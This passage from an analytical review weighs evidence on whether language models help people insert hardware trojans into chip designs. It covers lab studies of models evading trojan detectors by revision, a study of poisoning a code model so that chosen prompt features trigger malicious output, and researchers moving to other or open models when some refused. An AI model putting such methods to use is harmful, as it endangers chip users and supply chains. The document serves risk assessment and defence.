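The circuits were also small, at 52, 430 and 768 lines. CVA6 is 37 times as long as the largest. Three of the 14 trojans were poorly hidden because they would activate by themselves within ten milliseconds of normal operation, so any test that ran that long would set them off. They evidently got through the original tests because those were too short or did not check the parts of the circuit the trojans affected.

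For the journal version, the team used open-source software to produce layouts of the two smaller circuits, but the layout program ran out of memory on the encryption core. The results show that the trojans could get through the automatic steps between RTL and layout, but the team tested only isolated blocks, not a full chip.

### Trying again after detection

Later studies let the model see the detector's results and revise its work. In *LATENT*, Chaudhuri, Chaudhuri and Chakrabarty (2025) applied this to analog circuits, which work with continuously varying voltages instead of ones and zeros. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, on 15 circuits. After several rounds of revision, an average of 94% of the components the model added escaped detection, compared with 24% after one attempt.

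The detector was itself a language model, which the team rebuilt from a published description because the original code was unavailable. The same detector guided the revisions and judged the final result, so the 94% measures how well the trojans were fitted to that one detector. Another detector might have caught them.

Twelve of the circuits had only 20 to 25 connection points, and the team ran all its tests in simulation. The trojans were also easy to set off, since they were active over an average of 16% of the input range. Chaudhuri and colleagues compare this favourably with 34% for A2, the trojan that Yang and colleagues had built into a real processor. But A2 was designed for digital circuits, and the team inserted it at random points in analog ones for this comparison.

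*TrojanGYM*, which first appeared in January 2026, is a better test because it includes several models and a stronger detector. Sreekumar, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried four models on GHOST's three circuits and a RISC-V processor of their own, with four kinds of trojan for each. Each model had up to four attempts to evade the detector for every combination of circuit and trojan.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced trojans that escaped detection in 11 of 16 combinations (69%), compared with four (25%) each for GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. On the first attempt, Claude had succeeded in two of 16, no better than the average of the four models. Its advantage came from making better use of the detector's verdicts.

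Across all the models, 23 of 64 combinations (36%) escaped the detector. Sreekumar and colleagues describe the other 64% as detected, but this includes designs that did not compile or that failed their tests, which made up 40% of combinations on average. Roughly 60% of the working designs escaped. Claude's failure rate was 25%, and 11 of its 12 working designs escaped. The published detection rate therefore considerably overstates how well the detector worked, especially against Claude, the strongest model.

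The evasion figures may also be too high. The checks described in *TrojanGYM* test whether the circuit still does its normal job, but not whether the trojan does anything when triggered. In the GHOST study, six of the 21 designs that had passed the first two checks failed a check of whether the trojan worked. Some of the trojans that evaded detection in *TrojanGYM* may likewise have done nothing, which could have made them easier to hide.

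The set-up also assumes that the attacker can run the defender's detector, which is realistic if anyone can download the detector but not if a chip company keeps it private.

### Fifteen successes out of fifteen

The most recent of these studies, *CITADEL* (Thangellamudi, Saravanan and colleagues, October 2026), describes 15 trojans that GPT-5 wrote for five designs, including an encryption core, a small processor and a memory controller. All 15 compiled, passed synthesis and worked in simulation when triggered.

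However, people did some of the hardest work. GPT-5 ranked known types of hardware weakness by how well they suited each design, but a person chose one from the list and decided exactly which signal to alter. People also wrote the tests that activated the trojans. The study is therefore more relevant to an experienced engineer than to a novice.

Thangellamudi and colleagues do not report how many attempts they discarded before arriving at the 15. They write that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 often produced unstable circuits or overly sensitive triggers, but give no numbers for those either. The 100% figure therefore covers only the finished collection and cannot be compared with GHOST's 52%, which includes the failures.

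The team ran each design on up to 100,000 random inputs to test whether the trojans stayed hidden. This is a short test by industry standards, since a chip running at 100 MHz goes through 100,000 clock cycles in a thousandth of a second. The paper also claims that the trojans consistently evade existing detectors, but it presents no results from running any of those detectors.

### Earlier tools and human help

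Researchers had automated trojan insertion before they tried language models. Faruque and colleagues list seven earlier tools. Four must first learn from examples or by trial and error, and the other three depend on settings that a person chooses. Sreekumar and colleagues say that at least two of the tools could produce trojans that substantially reduced the accuracy of machine-learning detectors.

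Language models are more convenient than earlier tools because users can describe the intended effect in ordinary English, without collecting training examples or learning a specialised program. This could matter a great deal to someone who knows little about trojans, but the studies recruited no novices. Hardware security specialists wrote the instructions, supplied the designs and judged the results. None of the studies compared a model's success rate with an earlier tool's on the same circuits, so they cannot show whether models insert trojans more reliably.

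The instructions themselves may have mattered. In a further GHOST experiment on the 52-line circuit, Llama 3 produced two working trojans in ten attempts with the full set of instructions, and none in ten with either of two shorter versions. Ten attempts per version are too few to establish a difference, but the results are consistent with OpenLayout's results with experts' instructions.

The studies disagree about whether models will insert trojans on request. Sreekumar and colleagues write that they stayed with GPT-4 because GPT-5 would refuse. Thangellamudi and colleagues obtained all 15 of their trojans from GPT-5, although some other models blocked their research entirely. A model's refusal in one experiment is evidently a poor guide to what it will do in another. Refusals matter less for Llama, because anyone can download it and run it privately.

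Together, the results are fairly strong evidence that a current model can write a small trojan for a small, well-documented circuit. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 are no longer the best models available, so their scores probably understate what is now possible. There is much less evidence about large, private designs. Of these studies, only the one on CVA6 attacked a design of tens of thousands of lines and tested the result on hardware.

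### Detecting trojans in design code

Language models can also look for trojans. *TrojanWhisper* (Faruque, Jamieson and colleagues, 2024), by the team behind GHOST, tested three models on GHOST's 14 trojans. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro found all of them, whereas HW2VEC had missed nine and had not finished examining the other five. GPT-4o took about six seconds and cost less than one cent per design. The journal version of *Unleashing GHOST* appeared a year later and still warned of "undetectable" trojans, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

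The perfect score also calls for some caution, because every design in the test contained a trojan. A program that reported one trojan in every file, without reading any, would also have scored 100%. The same problem affects an experiment in *SENTAUR*, where GPT-4 raised concerns about all 17 hand-written trojans it examined. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's warnings might include false alarms.

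Faruque and colleagues made detection harder by having a model rename variables and restructure the code, which would prevent a detector from relying on suspicious names or remembered designs. Gemini still found all 14 trojans. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 each found 12, but Llama 3.1 raised six false alarms.

Researchers usually combine the two kinds of error in a single score, called F1. It uses precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of trojans that the detector finds:

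F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Llama 3.1 raised 18 alarms, of which 12 were correct, a precision of 67%. It found 12 of 14 trojans, a recall of 86%. Together these give an F1 score of 75%. A detector needs both high precision and high recall to score well, because F1 is closer to the lower of the two.

The detection method TrojanLoC reached an F1 of 99% in deciding whether a module contained a trojan, but such a high score can fall sharply outside the laboratory.

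Real trojans are rare, so a detector's F1 score can be much lower on a real chip than on a balanced test set. Suppose a detector finds 99% of trojans and wrongly flags 1% of clean modules. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its F1 is 99%. On a chip with 1,000 modules, only one of which contains a trojan, it would raise about ten false alarms along with the correct one, and its F1 would be about 17%. It might still be useful, since an engineer can check 11 modules far more easily than 1,000.

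The other reason is that new trojans may not resemble the ones in the training data. HW2VEC had an F1 of about 93% on Trust-Hub's trojans but missed all nine of GHOST's. A detector can score well by recognising the habits of the few people who wrote the examples, and a trojan written by a model or another engineer may not share those habits.

More varied training examples seem to help detectors. Sreekumar and colleagues rebuilt an earlier detector that had been trained on only 23 public designs. They trained the new version on 884 clean designs and 3,536 infected ones made with GHOST and GPT-4. The old detector had caught none of GHOST's 14 trojans, and the new one caught seven. That 50% is a fairer figure than the 60% in the abstract, which leaves out one of the three kinds of trojan. The detector could hardly distinguish that kind from clean code.

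This is the best support for the researchers' defensive reason, because trojans written by a model directly improved a detector. But the new detector gives a warning if any one of its four parts does, which tends to increase both correct and false alarms, yet it still missed half of a set of trojans made by 2024 models.

Finding the exact lines is harder than finding the infected file. In the original designs, only 32% of the lines GPT-4o marked as part of a payload actually were, and this fell to 20% after the code was altered. An engineer would still have to work out what the suspicious code did.

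All these detectors also need to read the design, so they can't check most purchased blocks, because suppliers lock them. Better detection in RTL would most help companies that inspect their own engineers' work or have enough bargaining power to make suppliers open their files.

### Corrupted models that write hardware code

*RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) examines a threat in which the model's user is the victim, whereas in the studies above the user is the attacker. Developers often improve a model's HDL code by training it on code from public websites, where an attacker could publish malicious examples.

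The team simulated this with Llama 3 8B, a small model. About 4–5% of the training examples for each targeted type of circuit were malicious. The model then wrote sound code for most requests but reliably added harmful changes when a request had features the attacker had chosen. In one case, the corrupted model produced a circuit that gave correct outputs but had a slower design, which testing the outputs alone would not reveal.

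A corrupted model is a supply-chain risk rather than a source of uplift, because the attacker must already know what malicious code to write and the model does not make that easier. Like a corrupted design tool, one corrupted model could affect many customers.

It could also give an outsider a way into a company's design, which the other studies assume the attacker already has. For that to happen, a developer would have to collect enough of the malicious examples, and an engineer would have to use the resulting code in a real chip. Mankali and colleagues supplied the examples themselves, so their experiment does not show how likely either step is.

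## Competitions and case studies with people using models

Student competitions involve people with a wider range of experience than the specialists who ran the laboratory studies. The best-known claim that language models help novices make malicious hardware comes from one of these competitions.

### The AI Hardware Attack Challenge

This contest is part of CSAW, an annual student-run cybersecurity event at New York University (NYU). Blocklove, Pearce and Karri, who had also worked on Chip-Chat, analysed two years of contest entries in their 2025 IEEE Security & Privacy paper, "Lowering the Bar". NYU Tandon, the university's engineering school, describes their findings in *Hammond Pearce*.

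Teams had to use generative AI to add an exploitable flaw to an open-source hardware design, such as a RISC-V processor or an encryption accelerator. They then had to demonstrate an attack that used the flaw. According to JBlocklove's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge*, a starter page for entrants, each team in 2023 could choose its own design and model. The rules in *CSAW Competition* required the altered design to run in simulation and pass synthesis, but teams did not have to manufacture a chip. They also had to submit all their prompts and the model's replies.

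The most effective entries came from teams that built automated tools to find a suitable place in a design, write a trojan and insert it with little human supervision. Other teams used a model to help them understand the design, decide where to attack and write what Blocklove called "relatively simple malicious code". The models' safeguards did not stop the teams from creating flaws that gave unauthorised access to memory, leaked encryption keys or crashed the system.

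Several successful teams had little hardware expertise. Two were undergraduate teams with minimal knowledge of chip design or security, and both produced flaws rated medium to high severity on standard scoring systems. The researchers concluded that models could help both novices and experts create trojans.

A shorter notice, NYU Tandon's *Brooklyn researchers warn AI can be weaponized to plant flaws*, calls the trojans "undetectable". The longer account calls them "hard-to-detect", which is better supported because two language models had found all of GHOST's trojans.

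### How much the model contributed

Every team had to use a model, so the contest could not measure the success rate without one, which is needed to calculate uplift. Even the success rate with a model can't be calculated from NYU Tandon's account, which gives neither the number of teams nor the number of inexperienced teams that failed. Two successes would be impressive if three inexperienced teams entered, but much less so if thirty did. Teams that gave up may never have submitted anything, so even a complete count of submissions could make the task look easier than it was.

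People had also inserted trojans for a CSAW contest long before language models could help. *Experiences in Hardware Trojan Design and Implementation* (2009), by Jin, Kupp and Makris of Yale University, describes how they added several to an encryption device for the 2008 event. They were hardware researchers, so their success does not show what a beginner could have done, but it means that a working trojan in a contest entry is not by itself evidence of uplift.

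Pogorelec (2026), in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, reported on a general cybersecurity contest that included teams working without AI, run by the training company Hack The Box. Teams with AI solved challenges faster, but the top human team solved more of them. The performance of the best teams is only weak evidence about typical ones. Xi, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *AI In Cybersecurity Education*, write that educators still lack validated ways to design and judge contests in which people may work with AI.

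The two undergraduate teams were also probably more motivated and better at programming than most students, since they had volunteered for a hardware hacking contest. They may have had expert help too. In 2025 each team had to have an adviser or mentor, according to CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2025* (2025). If the earlier contests had the same rule, an adviser could have suggested a target or spotted a mistake that the students would have missed.

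The open-source designs made the task easier because teams could read all the code, documentation and tests, and the model's training data probably included some of the code.

The judging criteria in *CSAW Competition* include a "theoretical CVSS score". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard scale for rating the severity of a flaw. It runs from 0 to 10 and combines how easily someone could exploit the flaw with how much damage would follow. A score from 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, and one from 7.0 to 8.9 is high.

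CVSS is meant for scoring flaws that already exist, so it does not measure how much skill it took to create them. Deleting one line might remove a password check and produce a severe vulnerability. The score also does not measure whether a chip company's engineers would notice the change before manufacture. The judges considered stealth separately, but entries did not have to get past a company's reviews and tests.

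The contest is still good evidence that people with little background can produce a working malicious design with a model's help, at least when someone gives them an open design and a deadline. The models they used are now several generations old. The contest is much weaker evidence about how many novices could do this, or how many of them needed the model.

Blocklove was also careful about the present danger, and described the work as preparing for problems that "don't exist in the real world yet".

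### The contests of 2025 and 2026

In the 2025 contest, teams added trojans at three levels of difficulty to an encryption core. Software checked whether each design still did its normal job, and judges then awarded further points by hand, including some for creative uses of AI. A team from the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur won.

Some of the leading entrants were far from novices. Md Omar Faruque, the lead author of the GHOST study, was the only member of one of the two third-place teams. The other team was made up of students from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI) and the University of Texas at Dallas, mentored by an associate professor.

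For the final, teams had to alter OpenTitan, an open-source design for a security chip, so that it still passed its standard tests. According to RPI's *Team TitanBreakers Places Third in 2025 CSAW AI Hardware Attack Challenges* (2025), the joint team found four exploitable bugs and implemented trojans. The students studied the design, formed theories about its weak points and used models to draft tests and small pieces of code, which they reviewed by hand. Using models saved them work, but they evidently knew what to look for and could tell when the output was wrong.

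In a related contest that year, students used models to attack a small physical board. Its organisers wrote in CSAW (2026) that models could be formidable "when properly directed by human expertise". They reported that success depended on highly specific prompts, which a novice would find harder to write.

IEEE HOST's *AI-based Hardware Attacks (AHA!) Challenge* (2026), a contest at the IEEE's hardware security conference, added a defence stage in spring 2026. Teams had one week to create trojans with AI and, later, another week to find the trojans in every other team's design. The rules allowed people to paste a trojan into the code but not to change it, and required the AI to do all the detection.

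This format could measure the share of AI-written trojans that other teams' AI systems catch. That share would be more realistic than most laboratory results because the attackers would not have tuned their trojans to one known detector. However, IEEE HOST's *HOST 2026 Awards* (2026) lists the three winning teams without scores or detection rates.

The third-place team at HOST included Kevin Immanuel Gubbi, who had led a UC Davis team in an earlier hardware contest, Hack@DAC. The UC Davis team built a partly automated AI system for finding and confirming security flaws. As in the 2025 CSAW contest, people who already build AI tools for hardware security did well.

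Texas A&M SETH Lab's *Autonomous LLM Silicon Red-Teaming & Hardware Exploitation Challenge* (2026) was a July 2026 contest at the Design Automation Conference (DAC) for agents that could attack chip designs by themselves. The tasks included finding flaws, inserting trojans and defeating methods that hide how a circuit works. Some of the targets were networks of gates, which are harder to read than RTL. The criteria included the agent's success rate, how little human help it needed and how well it handled different designs. The organisers' page gives no results.

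CSAW made its contest considerably harder in 2026 by no longer giving teams the design's source code. Teams received the configuration file for an FPGA on a teaching board, with basic documentation and tests, and had to work out from these how the circuit behaved before adding a trojan. CSAW's *AI Hardware Attack Challenge 2026* (2026) scheduled a two-week qualifying round and a 24-hour final in New York, where teams would use the physical boards.

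The new rules also state that "no human may write the actual hardware design" for the trojan or the demonstration of the attack, though teams may use conventional software alongside the AI. The ban on human-written designs makes it clearer how much of an entry is the model's work, which was often hard to tell in earlier contests.

People can contribute a lot without writing the design. They can choose the target, explain the board to the model, run the tests and discard bad attempts, and an adviser can help them. A successful entry would therefore be strong evidence that a model can write a trojan for an unfamiliar design, but it would not show that a beginner could have directed the model. CSAW lists winners for 2025 but none for 2026.

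### Contests about finding flaws

In HackTheSilicon, an older series of contests, participants instead try to find flaws that the organisers have planted in an open-source chip design. Since 2018 the series has held 15 contests with more than 1,600 participants. The skill is useful to both defenders and attackers, since an attacker who finds an accidental flaw in a chip may not need a trojan.

Anyone could in principle find the planted flaws by comparing the contest design with the public original. The organisers therefore required a detailed report on each flaw, including a demonstration that it could be exploited. They assumed that only someone who understood the flaw could write such a report.

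In *AttackonCTF*, Rostami, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue that models have broken this protection. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 50 flaws from three 2025 contests. In one version of the test, the models received only a list of the differences between the altered design and the original. In the other three, they received the altered code and could look up related material, including the original design. The models found 75% to 83% of the flaws.

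The team then had a model rewrite parts of the contest code so that it looked different but behaved the same, and repeated two of the tests.

| Information given to the models | Flaws found, before and after rewriting | Share of reports that were correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| List of differences from the original | 83% → 54% | 67% → 16% |
| Altered code, with the original design and a catalogue of known weaknesses to consult | 77% → 49% | 69% → 15% |

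False alarms increased far more than missed flaws. If each correct report covers one flaw, the first row implies that correct reports fell from about 42 out of 62 to about 27 out of 175. Someone without hardware training would struggle to tell those 27 from the false alarms.

Rostami and colleagues conclude that the models were comparing code rather than reasoning about security, but the results only partly support this. The rewriting added harmless differences by design, so a model given only a list of differences was almost certain to raise more false alarms. The models still found about half the flaws after the rewriting. Testing them without the original design would have separated comparison from reasoning more cleanly.

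The study nonetheless weakens the evidence from contests that use public designs. A model that has seen OpenTitan, or can look it up, has an advantage it would not have with a company's private chip. A convincing report is also no longer proof that the entrants understood the flaw. Contest entries are therefore a poor test of the entrants' own skill, though still a fair test of what they can do with a model.

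Contestants who know the field do not seem to rely on a model alone. In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions*, Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) describe combining GPT-4o with simulation, formal verification (mathematical checks of a design against stated rules) and other methods in three contests. They used conventional tools to check the model's findings. They also checked every security rule the model wrote, because such rules often refer to the wrong signals or get the timing wrong.

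The paper gives three examples of flaws that the team analysed with the model's help. Two of these also appear among the examples from formal verification, so in those cases the model may have made the work faster or easier more than it helped discover anything new. Three examples are too few to estimate how often that happens. The model also helped write code that reproduced known flaws, which is closer to an attacker's work, although the team gave it a full description of each flaw and the relevant files.

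### People doing harmless hardware work

A puzzle from the trading firm Jane Street gives some idea of how many people can now work with unfamiliar chip designs. In August 2026 the company published the layout of a small chip and invited readers to work out what it did. Jane Street's *Results from the ASIC puzzle* reports about 400 submissions from more than 30 countries. The entrants included high-school students and retirees as well as engineers, and AI wrote many of their tools.

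The chip turned out to check solutions to a logic puzzle. People had to recover the network of gates from the layout and then understand the logic, much as an attacker in a factory might have to. Jane Street made the first step easier by leaving the names of the standard cells in the file. It also supplied a practice design and a recording of the chip's signals. A commercial chip is far larger, and nobody would give an attacker these aids.

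One entrant's simulation of the chip matched the supplied recording perfectly, even though it treated every cell of one kind incorrectly. The mistake disabled one of the puzzle's rules, so the simulation could accept wrong answers. The entrant found the error by running more inputs and comparing the results with a second simulator, which a beginner might well not have done after seeing the first match.

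Jane Street did not compare people who used AI with people who didn't. The closest hardware study to such a comparison is a 2023 user study by Englhardt and colleagues, *Exploring and Characterizing Large Language Models for Embedded System Development and Debugging*. Participants tried to build an environmental sensor that sends its readings by long-range radio. Their success rate rose from 25% to 100% when they used a workflow that the researchers had designed around a language model. Some who succeeded had no experience of hardware or of C and C++, the languages used for most firmware.

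This gain of 75 percentage points, on a task that involves a physical device, is the best evidence that a model can help a novice with hardware. The study had only 15 participants, both novices and experts, so a rate of 25% represents at most three people. A gap that wide is probably not due to chance, but the true gain could be much smaller.

The participants also benefited from expert guidance, because the researchers had studied where models failed and built their advice into the workflow. Someone using a chatbot without that guidance might do worse. But current models are far stronger than those of 2023 and need less help to write working firmware.

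The task is most relevant to building an unusual device, such as a custom sensor or radio, and has little bearing on altering a processor.

In *WIP*, a case study at Oklahoma State University, Ash and Hu examined three conversations between GPT-4o and a fourth-year electrical engineering student they call Daniel. The first was about ordinary software. Daniel mostly pasted in error messages, and the model usually fixed each problem on the first attempt.

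The model also helped when Daniel wanted to power a small light from a battery. It warned that the battery could damage the light, calculated the resistance needed to protect it and suggested a standard part. In another project, details it gave about a radio receiver led Daniel to realise that the receiver could not do what the design required. This probably saved a long search for a nonexistent fault.

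The model was less reliable in long conversations about hardware. Daniel found that it dropped or changed details of the circuit and sometimes assigned several parts to the same pin. A short reminder usually fixed the mistake, but Daniel had to notice it first. Ash and Hu recommend that students lead the process and assertively correct the model. This is sensible advice for engineering students, but someone who has never wired a circuit would find it difficult to follow.

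Daniel said the model increased his confidence and reduced his frustration, but the study did not measure whether he solved more problems with it than he would have alone. One of his hardware sessions ended after an hour with the fault unresolved. The model had suggested further checks, but Daniel had no spare cables or second computer to try them with.

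## Which skills and resources are still scarce

An attacker can get stuck like the Oklahoma student without a spare cable, with plenty of advice and no means of acting on it.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) defines a bottleneck as a stage that presents significant hurdles for the attacker and so gives the defender a better chance to disrupt the attack. The Google DeepMind team looked for bottlenecks in software attacks by using records of real breaches and asking experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage in past cases. They argue that the main risk comes from AI cutting the cost of stages that used to be expensive, and that cutting the cost of stages that were already inexpensive matters much less.

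There seems to be no comparable cost study of hardware attacks, so the following ratings are judgements based on separate experiments, none of which followed an attack from beginning to end.

| What the attacker needs | How far models help | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design knowledge | A lot with small circuits and simple firmware, less with layouts and schematics | Benchmarks, laboratory trojans, student contests | High for small public designs, low for large private ones |
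| Knowledge of the target | A lot if the attacker has the design files, little otherwise | Work on open-source processors | Moderate |
| Access to the supply chain or device | Hardly at all | Studies that give the model the design, and confirmed historical cases | High |
| Manufacture | Little, beyond preparing the files | Price lists and terms of manufacturing services | High |
| Physical assembly | Some, through instructions | Small studies of simple devices | Moderate |
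| Concealment from testing | Some against public detectors, unknown against a company's own tests | Laboratory trojans | Low |
| Delivery | Some with persuasion, little with transport | Past campaigns without models | Low |

### Knowledge

Of the skills and resources in the table, design knowledge has probably become the least scarce. Undergraduates with minimal background have produced working malicious designs with a model's help. Knowing what to ask for and whether the answer is right is scarcer. Even Design Conductor's developers expect to need experienced architects.

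Attackers also need knowledge of the target. A model can explain an unfamiliar processor quickly if it is given the relevant documents, but the attacker may not have them. The strongest results come from public designs, so it is unclear how well models would do on a company's private code.

### Getting a chip made

Designing and manufacturing a chip traditionally cost millions of dollars, according to Hackster's *wafer.space Delivers 1,000 Chips of Your Own Design*. Shared production runs have made small chips far cheaper by letting many customers put their designs on the same wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips, and split the cost.

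| Service | Process | Lowest price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Tapeout, one run in 2025 | 130nm | €150 plus shipping | One chip on a test board, with room for a very small design |
| wafer.space, third run | 180nm | $2,000 early, then $3,000 | 1,000 chips of 4.9 mm² |
| Europractice, 2026 | 180nm | about €5,500 | 6 mm² on a shared run |
| Europractice, 2026 | 28nm | about €50,000 | 4 mm² on a shared run |
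| Europractice, 2026 | 12nm | €110,000 | 4 mm² on a shared run |

Europractice books space on shared fabrication runs. The figures for Europractice are its standard price per square millimetre for GlobalFoundries processes, multiplied by the minimum area. Universities can get discounts.

wafer.space's *GF180MCU Run 3* lists some of the designs from its first run. They include a processor that can run Linux, and a Japanese community project in which 14 novices each created analog circuits. Open design kits, free software and shared costs made this possible, so it would be wrong to count the fall in price as uplift from language models. A model might help more people reach the point of having something to manufacture.

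The services also have limits. Tiny Tapeout's *FAQ* says a standard design slot holds about 1,000 logic gates. Manufacture takes six to nine months, and customers should expect to wait up to a year for the finished board. Someone who finds a mistake in the finished chip has to pay and wait again.

Easy, cheap access to a factory can also disappear. Tiny Tapeout's *Customer FAQs* (2025) explains that Efabless, which had provided it, shut down unexpectedly in early 2025 when a funding round fell through. The factory never made one of the pending runs. Some replacement chips were available only on loan, and only in the EU and Switzerland. The market has since recovered somewhat, and Tiny Tapeout listed three open runs in November 2026.

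The services carry out ordinary commercial and legal checks. Under Tiny Tapeout's *Terms and Conditions*, every design is published, and the company may refuse any design. Customers must promise that their designs contain no malicious components, and must comply with export controls and sanctions. The company does not promise to review or test the designs. Europractice requires advance registration, and several of its factories also ask for export-control information. On GlobalFoundries runs, customers owe a cancellation fee if they can't supply a layout that follows the manufacturing rules.

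Some programmes are much more selective. NW-AI Hub (2026) describes a shared 28nm run for about 20 to 25 projects, open only to US entities. Reviewers assess every proposal for technical fit and readiness, and participants may not send the chips abroad.

Most of these checks concern whether the factory can make a chip and whether the customer may legally have it, so they don't replace a security audit. But the services help an attacker much less than one might expect from their prices. They manufacture the customer's own design and give no access to anyone else's. A small 180nm chip also can't replace a modern processor, and the attacker would still have to get a victim to use the chip.

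### Assembly, concealment and delivery

With good instructions, people can wire up a simple device in minutes. Finer work takes practice, and the published studies hardly test whether a model can replace that practice. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer known as bunnie, argued at a 2025 conference that fraud for profit dominates real hardware threats and has created a vast pool of people capable of more damaging attacks, according to Computer Weekly's *Warranty fraud fuels hidden army of hardware hackers*. If he is right, manual skill is less scarce than the academic literature implies, and a model adds less to what people can already do.

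How hard it is to conceal a trojan depends on where the attacker works. A trojan added by a designer has to get past colleagues and tests before tape-out. An attacker at the factory avoids those checks because, as *TroLLoc* (2024) points out, the trojan is added after them. For that attacker, the hardest part is finding empty space in a finished layout and connecting the trojan to a security-critical wire, according to *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019).

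Buyers can do little to verify hardware once it arrives. In *Supply Chain Security Talk*, bunnie explains that a computer can check a program's cryptographic signature before running it, but there is no equivalent check for a chip, short of inspecting every transistor and wire. Joe FitzPatrick, a hardware security trainer, told Threatpost in 2019 that after the Supermicro story, companies had asked him whether they should take their servers apart. He replied that they did not know what they were looking for.

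Concealment is therefore usually harder before the product ships than afterward. In the laboratory, models have evaded public detectors when they could see the results and try again. The least certain entry in the table is how well they would do against a chip company's private tests.

Delivering malicious hardware to its target is difficult partly because buyers can hide their identity. Tony Sager, a former NSA official, told Krebs on Security (2018) about the "blind buy", in which a government buys equipment without the seller knowing who the customer is. Sager called this a standard technique but also a continuing game of cat and mouse. A language model can't reveal a buyer whose identity the seller doesn't know, though it can help with the much easier problem of delivering a malicious USB device by writing a convincing letter to accompany it.

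### How the steps combine

An attack that needs several steps can fail at any of them, so the chance of complete success is the product of the separate chances:

chance of success = design × access × concealment × delivery

Suppose, for illustration, that these chances are 0.2 for design, 0.05 for access, and 0.5 for each of the other two. The attack then succeeds 0.25% of the time. If a model raises the chance of a successful design to 0.8, the attack's success rate quadruples to 1%. Even a perfect design would raise it to only 1.25%, because access succeeds one time in 20.

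The possible gain also depends on how hard the design step was without a model. Ready-made USB tools suggest that the chance of getting a working device was already high. If it was 90%, again an invented figure, raising it to 95% increases the overall chance of success by about 6% in relative terms. A perfect model could increase it by at most 11%.

This calculation can mislead if the people with access are also the people with skill. Imagine 1,000 would-be attackers, of whom 50 have access and 200 can do the design. If access and skill are unrelated, about ten people have both. If concealment and delivery each have a 0.5 chance of success, those ten would carry out 2.5 successful attacks on average. If a model raised the number who can do the design from 200 to 800, the average would rise to ten.

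Now suppose that 40 of the 50 people with access could already do the design because they work in the industry. They would achieve ten successful attacks without a model. A model that enabled 80% of the group to do the design would add none, since 80% already could. If none of the 50 could do the design, the same model would raise the expected number of successful attacks from zero to ten. The average skill of all would-be attackers therefore matters less than the skill of those with access.

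Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each attempt had a 0.25% chance, 100 independent attempts would have a 22% chance of at least one success. At 1% each, the chance would be 63%. But attempts to corrupt a chip are slow, and a failed one may expose the attacker. Retrying only the design is much faster and less risky. Five independent attempts with a 20% chance each would produce at least one working design 67% of the time, although the attacker would still have to recognise which one works.

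Murray and colleagues discuss other weaknesses of such models in their work on cyber risk. The models treat each step as a success or a failure, but real steps often succeed partly, and the quality of early work affects later steps. A carefully planned trojan, for example, may be easier to hide. Murray and colleagues' models also include little detail about how defenders might respond.

When no one in a group currently attempts an attack, a percentage increase cannot describe AI's effect, because the number of attackers without AI is zero. This applies to novices who would never have considered altering a chip without AI. Their attempts could add some successful attacks even at a very low success rate.

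### Four attackers

| Attacker | Already has | Largest likely gain from a model | Main remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Time and perhaps a little money | Basic design knowledge | Access, and recognising wrong answers |
| Skilled software attacker | Programming and security experience | Learning HDL and electronics | Access, and little reason to leave software |
| Insider at a design firm | Code, tools and colleagues' trust | Time, and expertise outside their own job | Reviews, tests and the risk of being caught |
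| State | Money, specialists and several routes to access | Speed and lower labour costs | Staying undiscovered |

Novices gain the most knowledge from language models but may gain the least ability to attack a processor. A simple device or a customised USB stick is a more realistic project for them. Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern in their ransomware models, where AI increased the number of attackers targeting small companies but barely changed the number targeting large ones. Those estimates are for software, so they are only an analogy for hardware.

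A skilled software attacker starts from a better position. Hardware description languages differ from ordinary code, but this attacker already knows how to test a program and not to trust an answer just because it sounds plausible. Access is still a problem, and the attacker has less reason to target hardware because their existing methods already work.

An insider already has access to the design, which models cannot supply. This person may be a competent designer with no security experience, or may understand only one part of the chip. A model could fill either gap. The insider's changes would still go through review, and the company's records may show who changed a file.

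States need a model's knowledge least, because they can hire people who already have it. The labor a model saves could still matter if a shortage of specialists limits how many operations a state runs at once. There is little public evidence about this. Murray and colleagues note that nobody could run a realistic uplift study of the most capable state attackers.

### Is access or expertise the real shortage?

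One view is that access and practical skill matter most, so language models help attackers only a little. The confirmed cases support this view, since the attackers in each controlled the product or its delivery. The laboratory studies support it indirectly, because their attackers start with access. Thangellamudi and colleagues, for instance, assume that the chip's designer and factory are honest and that a malicious integrator can edit the RTL. This assumption is reasonable for studying outsourced work, but very few people are in that integrator's position.

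Others argue that access is already widespread. Schneier on Security's *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (2019) warns that thousands of people have the opportunity to slip a back door into a product on their own. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) goes further and treats getting a trojan into the supply chain as no longer difficult, because companies outsource manufacturing and buy design blocks from small, new suppliers. On this view, many insiders lack only time and expertise, which models can provide.

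The 2015 claim is too strong. Outsourcing gives more people a position in the supply chain, but each can usually reach only certain products, and outsiders still have no position. The paper also makes the claim as background to a technical proposal and does not test it.

There is better evidence that an expert insider needs little time. *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2021) describes a manufactured 65nm chip with four encryption cores, each containing a trojan. The trojans worked in every sample tested, and Perez and Pagliarini report that an attacker inside a factory could mount the entire attack in a little over an hour.

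The expert attackers in the 7nm contest spent about 1,080 hours, but they were developing methods against defended layouts, whereas Perez and Pagliarini timed a method they had already developed. Expertise and preparation presumably account for most of the difference in time. A model might help attackers who lack them, although models doing physical design still depend heavily on engineers' instructions.

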